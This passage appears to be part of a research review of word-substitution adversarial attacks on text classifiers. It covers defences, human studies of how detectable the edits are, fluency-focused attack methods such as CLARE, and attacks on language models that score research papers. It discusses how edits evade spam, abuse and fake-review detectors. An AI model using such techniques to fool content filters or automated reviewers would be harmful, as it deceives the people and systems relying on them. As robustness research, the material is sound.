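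This supports the idea that many of the attacks succeed because the input is unfamiliar, though about half of the attacks on AG News still worked. The training may also have made BERT respond similarly to similar words, which would protect it against good synonyms as well as bad ones.

### Averaging over altered copies

Hauser and colleagues then made eight copies of each text to be classified, replaced 40% of the words in each copy at random, and added up the model's outputs. Together with the training, this cut TextFooler's success rate to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp. Accuracy on normal AG News articles fell from 94.6% to 93.8%.

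Averaging works so well partly because the attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves many texts just past the model's decision boundary. On average across three attacks, masking a random 5% of the words restored the correct label for 63% of the AG News texts that still fooled BERT after the special training.

Hauser and colleagues attacked the model without averaging and then applied the averaging to the finished texts, so the 3.9% doesn't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who can query it. Such an attacker could look for edits that still work after averaging. Hauser and colleagues expected this to be difficult but didn't test it.

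Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested a similar defence, SAFER, by attacking the whole system. TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of AG News articles without SAFER and on 66.1% with it. The rate fell to 50.3% when SAFER used the same synonym list as the attacker, as Hauser and colleagues' defence does.

SAFER did much better when the altered copies voted on the label instead of averaging their scores, with an attack success rate of 17.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attacker losing useful feedback, because a single edit seldom changes the vote. An attack designed for label-only access might do better than TextFooler here.

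These results depend heavily on the set-up. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, also tested SAFER against TextFooler and report that BERT still classified 88.1% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 39.5% in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

Bao and colleagues' defence makes random replacements only in texts it detects as attacked, and it favours common words. On MR, accuracy under attack was 66.0%, compared with 55.4% for SAFER and 16.9% for ordinary BERT. The defence kept accuracy on normal reviews at 86.6%, while SAFER lowered it to 79.0%.

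A defence that works doesn't prove that the attacked texts were nonsense. Averaging can also correct the label of a well-written adversarial example if the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the right one. And if an edit turns praise into criticism, the model's new label is correct, but changing it back still counts as a success for the defence in these tests.

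## What human readers notice

When researchers first asked people about TextFooler's texts, they got favourable answers. Later researchers asked more people more pointed questions and got much worse results. When TextFooler edits a film review, readers can usually still tell whether it is positive or negative, but they often disagree that it means the same as the original. Across nine attacks, readers suspected that a computer had altered about six in ten of the edited texts, compared with two in ten of the unedited ones.

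### The first ratings

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 texts that TextFooler edited to attack an LSTM on MR and 100 that it edited to attack BERT on SNLI. Two native English speakers with a university-level education completed each of three tasks. They rated the grammar of shuffled original and edited texts from 1 to 5, and they labeled each text. They also rated each edited text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

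| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the original texts (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the edited texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for both versions | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that people see little difference between the original and edited reviews, but their average similarity score of 0.91 is hard to interpret. It could mean that 9% of the edited reviews were dissimilar to the originals and the rest were similar, or that 18% were ambiguous and none were dissimilar.

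### Asking about the change itself

Morris and colleagues asked about meaning more directly. As in their tests of TFAdjusted, ten workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes to each text preserved its original meaning. The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differing characters highlighted.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers gave the most common answer.

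Workers asked to tell TextFooler's edited MR reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time. They labeled 57.0% of the edited reviews as computer-altered, but also 18.6% of the originals, so 43% of the edited reviews passed as real even though the workers were looking for alterations.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge single edits from four attacks on AG News and Yelp. For each attack, ten workers rated 100 pairs of words without context, and five workers each rated another 100 edits in 11-word snippets with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

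| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

People rejected or doubted about three quarters of the edits even from TextFooler, which scored best. PWWS scored much lower with context than without it, which is consistent with it often choosing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The two BERT-based attacks scored slightly better with context, where their words at least fit the sentence, but still had the lowest scores.

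### Why the ratings differ so much

The table shows TextFooler's average scores for meaning, converted to a scale from 0 (the worst possible answer) to 1 (the best). The comparison is only rough because the answer choices differed.

| Study | What people compared | What they judged | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, MR | Whole reviews | Whether the texts are similar | 0.91 |
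| Morris and colleagues, MR | Whole reviews, changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 0.59 |
| Hauser and colleagues, AG News and Yelp | 11-word snippets, change highlighted | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 0.41 |

The number of edits can't explain the gap. The MR reviews that Jin and colleagues used had about three edits each, while participants in Hauser and colleagues' survey judged one edit at a time. Several edits should do more damage than one, yet the whole reviews scored much higher.

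A likelier explanation is that raters were asked whether the sentences were "similar". Two sentences that differ by one word are similar in an obvious way, even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk has a ready-made questionnaire with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and that this wording favours synonym attacks.

Even asking people directly about meaning can produce unreliable answers. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues were surprised when many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning. The workers may have been judging whether both words fit the sentence. The researchers then added an explanation, and test pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "sofa" and "couch" so they could reject workers who gave strange answers.

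How researchers display the texts also affects the ratings. Hauser and colleagues argue that people who compare two long documents won't bother to look for a few changed words, so a survey should show them the changed passages. This tests the edits better but reflects normal reading less well, because a highlighted word in a short snippet gets far more attention than it would in a full review. The snippet may also leave out sentences that make the reviewer's opinion clear.

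None of the three studies reports ratings of the same texts under both wordings, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the question. The more direct question is the better test of whether an edit preserves meaning. Asking people to label the text is a better test of whether the reviewer's opinion has survived, and the early result of 92% on that test has held up fairly well.

### A survey of 378 people

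Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks. They also reviewed earlier work and found that most papers that introduced a word-replacement attack and tested it on people used only two to six participants, while two papers had no participants.

The researchers ran the attacks against DistilBERT on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and MR, and produced 25,283 successful adversarial texts. The survey used texts of up to 50 words and had 378 participants. The researchers recruited 178 of them through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and paid the other 200 through Prolific, a site for finding survey participants. Of all the participants, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency.

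The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Each person saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, one at a time. They chose a label, answered questions about grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer also marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. Each person saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to mark exactly that many.
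3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals, and judged whether the edits had added grammatical errors and whether they had preserved the meaning.

The first part gave these results.

| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers suspected a computer | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.60 |

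Readers mislabeled 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals, so the edits raised their error rate by about 17 percentage points.

The suspicion rates are close to those Morris and colleagues found. Readers suspected 61.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler in this survey and 57.0% in the earlier one, compared with 21.4% and 18.6% of the original texts. Because the two surveys had different participants, their agreement is good evidence that readers who are asked to look notice something wrong with more than half of the short reviews that TextFooler alters.

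Readers with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for readers with limited proficiency. Proficiency made no clear difference to how often people chose the correct label.

#### Finding the changed words

Readers who suspected a text had been altered found 45.3% of its changed words without help. This figure leaves out altered texts that readers took for human writing, so the share across all altered texts would be lower. When readers knew how many words to look for, they found 52.4%.

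Some of these would have been lucky guesses. Going by Dyrmishi and colleagues' editing figures, the attacks had changed a little under a quarter of the words in these texts, so someone marking words at random would have found about that share. The readers did roughly twice as well as chance, but missed nearly half of the changed words.

#### Clarity and suspicion

The less clear an altered text was, the more often readers suspected it. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". They suspected very clear altered texts only slightly more often than original reviews, 21.4% of which they suspected.

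### The nine attacks compared

The table shows the results by attack. In the last column, 1 means that the altered text doesn't preserve the original meaning, 2 that it "somehow" does, 3 that it "almost" does and 4 that it does. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another genetic attack.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Changed words found, number known | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
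|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |

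The first three attacks take their replacements from masked language models. BAE and CLARE drew less suspicion than TextFooler, and readers found fewer of their changed words. But readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of their texts, close to the 50% they would get by guessing.

In the other 44.6% of cases, the reader agreed with the victim model's supposed mistake.

Readers found BERT-Attack's edits slightly more suspicious than TextFooler's, but its edits preserved the correct label more often than those of BAE and CLARE, perhaps because it excludes antonyms as replacements in sentiment tasks.

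TextFooler has the opposite problem to BAE. Readers labeled 85.9% of its texts correctly, which wasn't significantly different from the 88.8% for original texts. But they still suspected most of its texts, and they rated how well it preserved meaning about halfway between "somehow" and "almost".

An attacker who wants to fool both the model and its users needs a text that readers still label correctly and don't find suspicious. The published figures give only a range for how often both happened. For TextFooler, readers accepted 38.5% of the texts as human writing and mislabelled 14.1%, so between 24.4% and 38.5% of the judgements met both conditions. For BAE, the range is 4.8% to 49.4%.

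The particle swarm attack takes its replacements from HowNet. Readers suspected 68.5% of its texts, more than for any other attack, and labeled only 63.5% correctly. This casts doubt on the idea that HowNet's replacements are close enough in meaning to work without a word-similarity filter.

#### How typical the texts were

To cover every level of editing, Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the texts by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%, and sampled from each group. The survey therefore contained many heavily edited texts. In the first part, 149 of the 192 ratings of TextFooler's texts were of texts with more than 20% of the words changed. TextFooler changed an average of only 16.7% of the words when it attacked BERT on MR.

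Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, so the suspicion rate for a typical batch of attacks might be lower than 60.3%. For TextFooler the difference is probably small, since Morris and colleagues picked successful attack texts at random and still found a rate of 57.0%.

The sampling is a bigger problem when comparing attacks. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, so readers saw only lightly edited texts from these two, but saw texts from other attacks with up to 40% of the words changed. This may partly explain FGA's low suspicion rate and both attacks' high scores for preserving meaning.

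More edits also made the meaning less clear and less faithful to the original, as we would expect from Hauser and colleagues' accumulation estimate, but they didn't affect how often readers gave the correct label. This may be because an attack that succeeds with a single edit has often replaced the word that carried the reviewer's opinion. Some lightly edited texts would then be as likely as heavily edited ones to express the opposite opinion.

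#### Readers who know what to look for

Participants read at the start of the questionnaire that a program may have replaced some of the words, and half of the texts in the first part did have replaced words. People reading reviews on a website get no such warning, so they might overlook a strange word or blame it on a careless writer or a bad translation.

In the survey, where half the texts were altered, a reader who suspected a computer was right about 74% of the time. If only one review in 100 were altered and readers were just as suspicious, their suspicions would be right about 3% of the time. A moderator who removed texts on this kind of suspicion would remove many more normal texts than attacked ones.

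All the texts were short English reviews, and the only task was to label them positive or negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that people may read longer texts differently and results could change with more formal writing, such as journalism.

### The puzzling result on grammar

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors don't make a text more suspicious. In the first part of the survey, people answered "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" to a question about each text's grammar. Among the altered texts, they suspected 44.6% of those marked "Yes", 73.0% of those marked "No" and 63.6% of the rest. The researchers take "Yes" to mean that the text contains errors, so texts with errors appear to draw less suspicion than texts without them.

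However, the question in the published questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?" A "Yes" should mean that the grammar is fine. On this reading, people suspected 73.0% of the texts that broke the rules and 44.6% of those that didn't, as one would expect.

The same change would explain two other strange results. According to the published figures, BERT-Attack had the smallest share of texts containing errors (23.7%), but when people compared its texts with the originals, they said the edits had added errors to 55.4%, the highest share for any attack. CLARE had the largest share of texts containing errors (53.8%) but the smallest share with added errors (16.4%).

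These two measures of bad grammar should rise together, but their correlation across the nine attacks is −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so one tends to fall as the other rises. If the first measure actually gives the share of texts that follow the rules, BERT-Attack is worst on both and CLARE is best on both.

Strangely, people also seemed to report fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret this as a difference between human and automatic judgments of grammar. But if "Yes" means that the grammar is fine, both people and LanguageTool found more errors in texts with more changed words.

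It is also possible to estimate how many texts readers thought were ungrammatical. The published 38.9% would be the share of "Yes" answers. The overall suspicion rate of 60.33% has to be the weighted average of the rates for the three answers, so the share n of "No" answers must satisfy

0.389 × 44.6 + n × 73.0 + (0.611 − n) × 63.6 = 60.33.

This gives n ≈ 0.44, so readers would have thought that about 44% of the altered texts broke the rules and been unsure about 17%.

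The mix-up is an inference from the published tables and questionnaire, and other explanations are possible. The online form may have worded the question differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn against comparing the two grammar measures, because they come from different texts in different settings. Readers might take errors as a sign of a human author, though this wouldn't explain why BERT-Attack and CLARE swap places. Dyrmishi (2023) has published the questionnaire answers, so a recount could settle whether there was a mix-up.

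The question about added errors doesn't have this problem, because a "Yes" clearly means that the edits introduced errors. People answered "Yes" for 40.6% of the altered texts across all nine attacks. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, which fits with other evidence that it misses many errors.

### When every word matters

A changed name or date matters far more in a factual claim than in a film review. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how people judged attacks on a fact-checking system. Six teams competed to fool classifiers that detect misinformation, and the organisers took 100 successful texts from each team's attacks on a version of RoBERTa hardened against them.

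One organiser and one participant judged each edited text next to its original, with the differences highlighted. They marked the edit as preserving the meaning, changing it or making the text nonsensical. A third person settled disagreements. Initial agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table compares their judgements with the average BLEURT similarity score for the same set of attacks.

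| Team | Type of edit | BLEURT score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters or replaced words | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Several word-level attacks, including CLARE | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Beam search with replaced and deleted words | 0.84 | 7% |

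The three teams that relied on changing words preserved the meaning in at most 14% of their texts. Two of them, OpenFact and TextTrojaners, had higher BLEURT scores than MMU_NLP, although people thought nearly all of MMU_NLP's texts kept their meaning. OpenFact and TextTrojaners also took the top two places in the competition's automatic ranking, while SINAI came last.

The CheckThat! Lab's published *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 680 judgements rather than 600. The difference barely affects the overall result, since people said the edit preserved the meaning in 47% of the listed judgements, compared with 48% in the published team results.

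The same attacks would fail less often on reviews than these figures suggest. The organisers chose fact-checking because small edits can matter a lot there, and their instructions counted any changed name, date or place as a change of meaning. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of changing 1990 to 1991. The human judges also rated only meaning, and a text full of oddly shaped letters could keep its meaning but still make readers suspicious.

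TextTrojaners used the extended beam search in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Across all the misinformation tasks, the attack repeatedly inserted the same few words, including "facts" (559 times), "advertisement" (488) and "caps" (301). The researchers suggest that "facts" makes a text look more factual to the classifier and "advertisement" makes it look commercial. One edited text contains the phrase "pretends to Advertements the advertisement advertisement".

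Changed names can look harmless to the researchers who design an attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new genetic attack with BAE and A2T on several datasets, partly by having the researchers read examples themselves. In a news article, BAE inserted a word to produce "Congress senate", while the new attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate".

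The researchers describe the new attack's edits as subtle, and they read better than "Congress senate". But the Senate is only one of the two chambers of Congress, so the edit changes what the article reports and would count as a change of meaning under the competition's rules. The researchers also observe that all three attacks tended to replace names and abbreviations.

### Long documents

A few odd words are much easier to miss in a long text. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and other language models that score research papers. They used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to replace words so that the models would score a paper higher, and limited the search to the 50 most important words.

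They then tested 31 master's and PhD students who knew the field. The students first saw two papers and tried to pick the edited one, with the option of saying they couldn't tell. Next, they saw a single edited paper and tried to find the paragraph that the attack had changed.

| Result | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't tell which paper was edited | 45% | 72% |
| Accuracy in picking the edited paper | 63% | 50% |
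| Accuracy in finding the edited paragraph | 26% | 8% |

Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest of the attacks they tested because students picked the edited paper no more often than chance. This result rests on very few answers. For each attack, the accuracy and the share of students who couldn't tell add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must leave out those students. The percentages would fit 29 answers per attack. Among students who did choose a paper, that would mean 10 of 16 were correct for TextFooler and 4 of 8 for BERT-Attack.

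The paragraph results are more informative because few students declined to answer. On the same assumption, seven out of 27 found the paragraph TextFooler had edited, and two out of 26 found the one BERT-Attack had edited. Most students chose the wrong paragraph even though they knew that the paper contained an edit and which attack had made it.

Length and vocabulary may explain the difference from the short reviews. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack might change ten words in a 50-word text, while a research paper has thousands of words, so a few edits are easier to miss. Technical writing is also full of unfamiliar terms. TextFooler changed "The model can also be used" to "The paragon can also be used", which would stand out in a short review but might pass for jargon in a paper.

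An edit that readers don't notice can still be invalid. In the same sentence, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is grammatical and sounds normal in a machine learning paper but means the opposite.

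## Whether the edits can read naturally, and whether it matters

Some natural-looking edits fool a classifier, but neither people nor programs find them reliably. Attacks designed for fluency produce better English, but they often change the meaning. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs readable text, and the answer depends mostly on who will read it.

### People as attackers

Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could write good attacks. They recruited 43 workers on Mechanical Turk and asked each to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel four IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, a web page showed the classifier's new prediction and confidence. It also highlighted the words that affected the prediction most.

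The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews (two submissions failed for technical reasons). Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the texts from 1 to 5. In the table, the figures for queries and naturalness cover only successful texts that kept the original sentiment. The last column shows how often LanguageTool found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

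| Attacker | Success | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries | Drop in naturalness | More grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 0.50 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 0.20 | 92.4% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | −0.16 | 37.1% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 0.17 | 22.4% |

People fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment in about 28% of the reviews (0.488 × 0.58). Their successful texts were not significantly more or less natural than those of the automatic attacks.

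In one example, a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". Raters gave the edited review 4.3 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original, and still read it as very negative. They saw the whole review, so the rest of the text probably made the reviewer's opinion clear.

The task was hard, and the workers took an average of 111 minutes for their four reviews. In a practice round where they didn't have to preserve meaning or grammar, they succeeded on 86% of the reviews. Language researchers who tried the full task did worse than the workers. But failing after a few dozen attempts doesn't show that a review has no good edit, since the automatic attacks tried hundreds or thousands of texts.

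The workers' average of 10.9 queries is also misleadingly low because it excludes the queries used to highlight the important words. Highlighting a 215-word review once takes about 215 queries, which would bring the total to about 226. That is still less than half of TextFooler's 515, but not far below BAE's 293.

#### How people chose their words

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analysed the attacks that kept the original sentiment. People chose much more common replacement words than the programs did. Their replacements were about 1.8 times rarer than the original words, compared with 4.5 times for the genetic attack and 12 times for TextFooler. These ratios are converted from average logarithms.

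People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automatic attack except the genetic one. These figures may be unreliable, because the average distances for TextFooler and the genetic attack are larger than the attacks' own filters should allow for a single edit.

About 21% of the words people inserted expressed sentiment, compared with 14% for TextFooler and 4% for BAE. People didn't start with the highlighted words, but their attacks were somewhat more likely to succeed when they replaced words that mattered more to the classifier.

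An automatic attack can't copy this strategy just by avoiding rare words. In earlier tests, restricting attacks to common replacements made them much weaker. People can think of a common word that suits the sentence, but an attack can only choose from its candidate list.

#### Rewriting whole statements

Attackers have more options if they can rewrite whole sentences. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and Llama 3.3 reworded statements about personal events to try to fool a classifier that labels such statements truthful or deceptive. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per statement and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

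Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive statements pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of the truthful statements pass as deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people. The researchers' text analysis suggests that Llama made general changes that the classifier associates with truth, whereas people used specific signs of deception.

Llama also preserved the meaning better. Separate raters judged whether each version followed from a summary of the original statement. They scored the human-written versions lower than the originals, so Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated of those 293 versions before calculating the success rates. The researchers didn't have to remove any of Llama's for this reason. A modern language model can therefore fool a classifier without losing the meaning, at least when it can rewrite freely and its usual style favours the target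 label.

### Methods built for fluency

Recent attacks use more of the surrounding text to choose their edits. The genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* hides a randomly chosen word and uses up to four words on each side to estimate a vector for the missing word. It then takes the words with the closest vectors and picks the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

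In the best case, this attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE. But it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and the edited texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Like BAE, it suggests replacements without using the hidden word. It also has no filter for meaning or part of speech.

*Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) describes an attack that can make changes across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. A language model repeatedly revises the text to balance fooling the victim model against sounding natural. If an attack adds the scores for these two goals, a large gain in one can offset a loss in the other, so a high total doesn't guarantee that the text reads naturally.

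*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two automated methods that use large language models to write the attacks. Both are designed to produce natural text that keeps the original meaning while fooling the target model. The paper reports that this text also fools models the attacker never queried.

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier attack that also uses a large language model, and illustrates the two faults the attack is meant to avoid. One review promised that "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting". TextFooler changed the end of this to "recompense with some wondrous acting", which is ungrammatical. BAE changed "fine acting" to "bad acting", which is grammatical but reverses the praise.

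#### Matching the sense of a word

Chiang and Lee recommend identifying which sense of a word the sentence uses, then taking synonyms only for that sense. This makes the candidate list much shorter, so the attacker has fewer chances to change the label. A mistake about the sense can also still let in the wrong synonyms.

Edits also read more naturally when the replacement has the same part of speech as the original word. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the example of replacing "like" with "similar", which is ungrammatical when "like" is a verb.

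### CLARE

The CLARE attack, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can change the length of a text as well as its words. It uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill gaps in the text.

1. At each position, try hiding the word, adding a gap after it, or merging it with the next word into one gap. These are the replace, insert and merge edits. Merging applies only to noun phrases.
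2. For each gap, list the words z that satisfy P(z | the surrounding text) > k and keep the text's similarity to the original above a threshold ℓ.
3. From each list, pick the word that lowers the correct label's probability most. Keep only the best of the three edits at each position.
4. Make the edits in order, starting with the one that lowers the probability most, until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit.

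Raising k makes the text more fluent but leaves fewer words to choose from. The table shows this trade-off on AG News, where the original articles had a perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success | Perplexity | Added grammatical errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 331 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a perplexity filter | 23.1% | 145 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
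| CLARE | 79.1% | 86 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| CLARE without the threshold k | 95.7% | 163 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

CLARE succeeded more often without the fluency threshold, but its texts became much worse. Adding a fluency filter to TextFooler cut its success rate by more than half, and the texts still had over twice the perplexity of the originals. CLARE does better partly because it can make more kinds of edits. It succeeded on 66.7% of the articles with replacements alone and on 68.1% with insertions alone.

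People also preferred CLARE's English to TextFooler's. When they compared 300 pairs of edited articles for fluency and grammar, they chose CLARE in 42.5% of answers, TextFooler in 8.9% and neither in the rest. People assigned the original topic to 68% of CLARE's articles and 70% of TextFooler's, but to only 71% of the unedited articles, so this test could easily miss damage to the meaning. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey of sentiment texts, readers correctly labelled only 55.4% of CLARE's texts.

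One of CLARE's examples shows how an insertion can be fluent and still invalid. In a story about someone trying a spell, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". The original means the spell failed, while the edited version could mean it worked as planned. The task was to judge whether the story implied a second sentence about the spell not working, so the edit may have changed the correct answer.

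### Does an attacker need readable text?

Many researchers assume that it matters whether the edits read naturally. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and bad grammar, so texts containing them are unlikely to work against a real system. The survey accepts such texts only for making a model more robust. *LBA* still defines adversarial texts as ones whose changes people can't perceive.

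Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research shouldn't require edits to go unnoticed. People who post abuse want to get past a filter and still insult someone, and don't mind if readers can see that they altered the text. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar. They acknowledge that fluent spam and fake news work better, but would sacrifice fluency if it conflicts with the main goals.

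To disguise an offensive message, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which ruined the message. An imitation of a real attacker instead put a space inside a swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end, which left the insult easy to read.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that text aimed at people has to convince them as well as get past a detector. They cite a fake news story edited to refer to "Donald Hobo", which would be unlikely to fool a reader even though it might fool a detector. They also say that the right criteria depend on the use, and they exempt attacks on systems that don't involve people. Visible changes also do no harm to the attacker in the case of the pirated document that Morris and colleagues describe.

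Both sides agree that edited text must keep its message when it is aimed at people. This requirement rules out many word-replacement attacks, regardless of style. The two sides still disagree about texts that keep their message but look altered, where it helps to consider particular systems.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks on BERT classifiers for spam, fake reviews and other security tasks. They also built a simple attack called ROCKET, which adds distracting words and misspells others. All the attackers could see only the classifiers' predicted labels. The last column shows how well people thought the edited fake reviews preserved their original message.

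| Attack | Success on SpamAssassin emails | Success on Enron emails | Success on computer-generated reviews | Message preserved in fake reviews (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.2% | 0.1% | 18.2% | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 0.3% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 1.4% | 94.6% | 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.9% | 1.0% | 67.2% | 1.56 |
| ROCKET | 1.1% | 6.5% | 97.2% | 1.78 |

#### A spam filter

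Hardly any attack worked on the two spam datasets, so the readability of the edits made little practical difference. The word-replacement attacks were at a disadvantage because they normally rely on scores, but even ROCKET, which needs only labels, succeeded on at most 6.5% of the emails.

How much good English matters in spam that gets through depends on the scam. An advert can still work with misspelled words if the reader understands the offer. A fake bank email needs to look professional, so the objection from Dyrmishi and colleagues is stronger there.

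#### A review site

The case for requiring natural text is stronger for fake reviews, because shoppers can ignore a review that looks strange. BERT-Attack fooled the detector of computer-generated reviews 94.6% of the time, but its edited reviews scored only 0.45 out of 2 for preserving the message. ROCKET did well on both measures. However, the human raters judged only whether the message was preserved, and a shopper may understand a misspelled review without trusting it.

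If a site counts a review's star rating, an attacker's five-star review raises the product's average even when no one believes the text. The attacker then mainly needs to fool the detector, and how naturally the text reads matters only if shoppers or moderators look at it.

#### An automated grader

If only a program grades an essay, the student doesn't need to keep the text readable or even preserve its meaning. The priorities that Chen and colleagues propose don't quite fit this case, because there is no message for a human reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues would accept nonsense here, because they make an exception for systems without people.

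The definition of a successful attack also has to change. In sentiment analysis, an edit that reverses a text's meaning can make the model's new answer correct. In essay grading, a model that gives a high mark to an essay full of nonsense is still wrong, because the essay now deserves a lower mark. If a teacher also reads the essay, the student again needs good grammar and a text that doesn't look altered.

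### What nonsensical edits reveal

An unnatural text can still expose a fault in a model. If a model labels "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative, any reader can see that the label is wrong. Odd edits can also reveal which words a model depends on and how it handles unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues consider these valid uses of synonym attacks, provided the edited texts are good enough for the purpose.

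A high attack success rate doesn't mean the model would fail as often when people word things differently. Some of the successes are invalid, and the attack searches for the wording most likely to cause an error, which ordinary writers don't do.

In the experiments with RoBERTa and Llama 3 8B described earlier, random synonyms and simple rewording fooled the models far less often than edits found by a search guided by the model's output.

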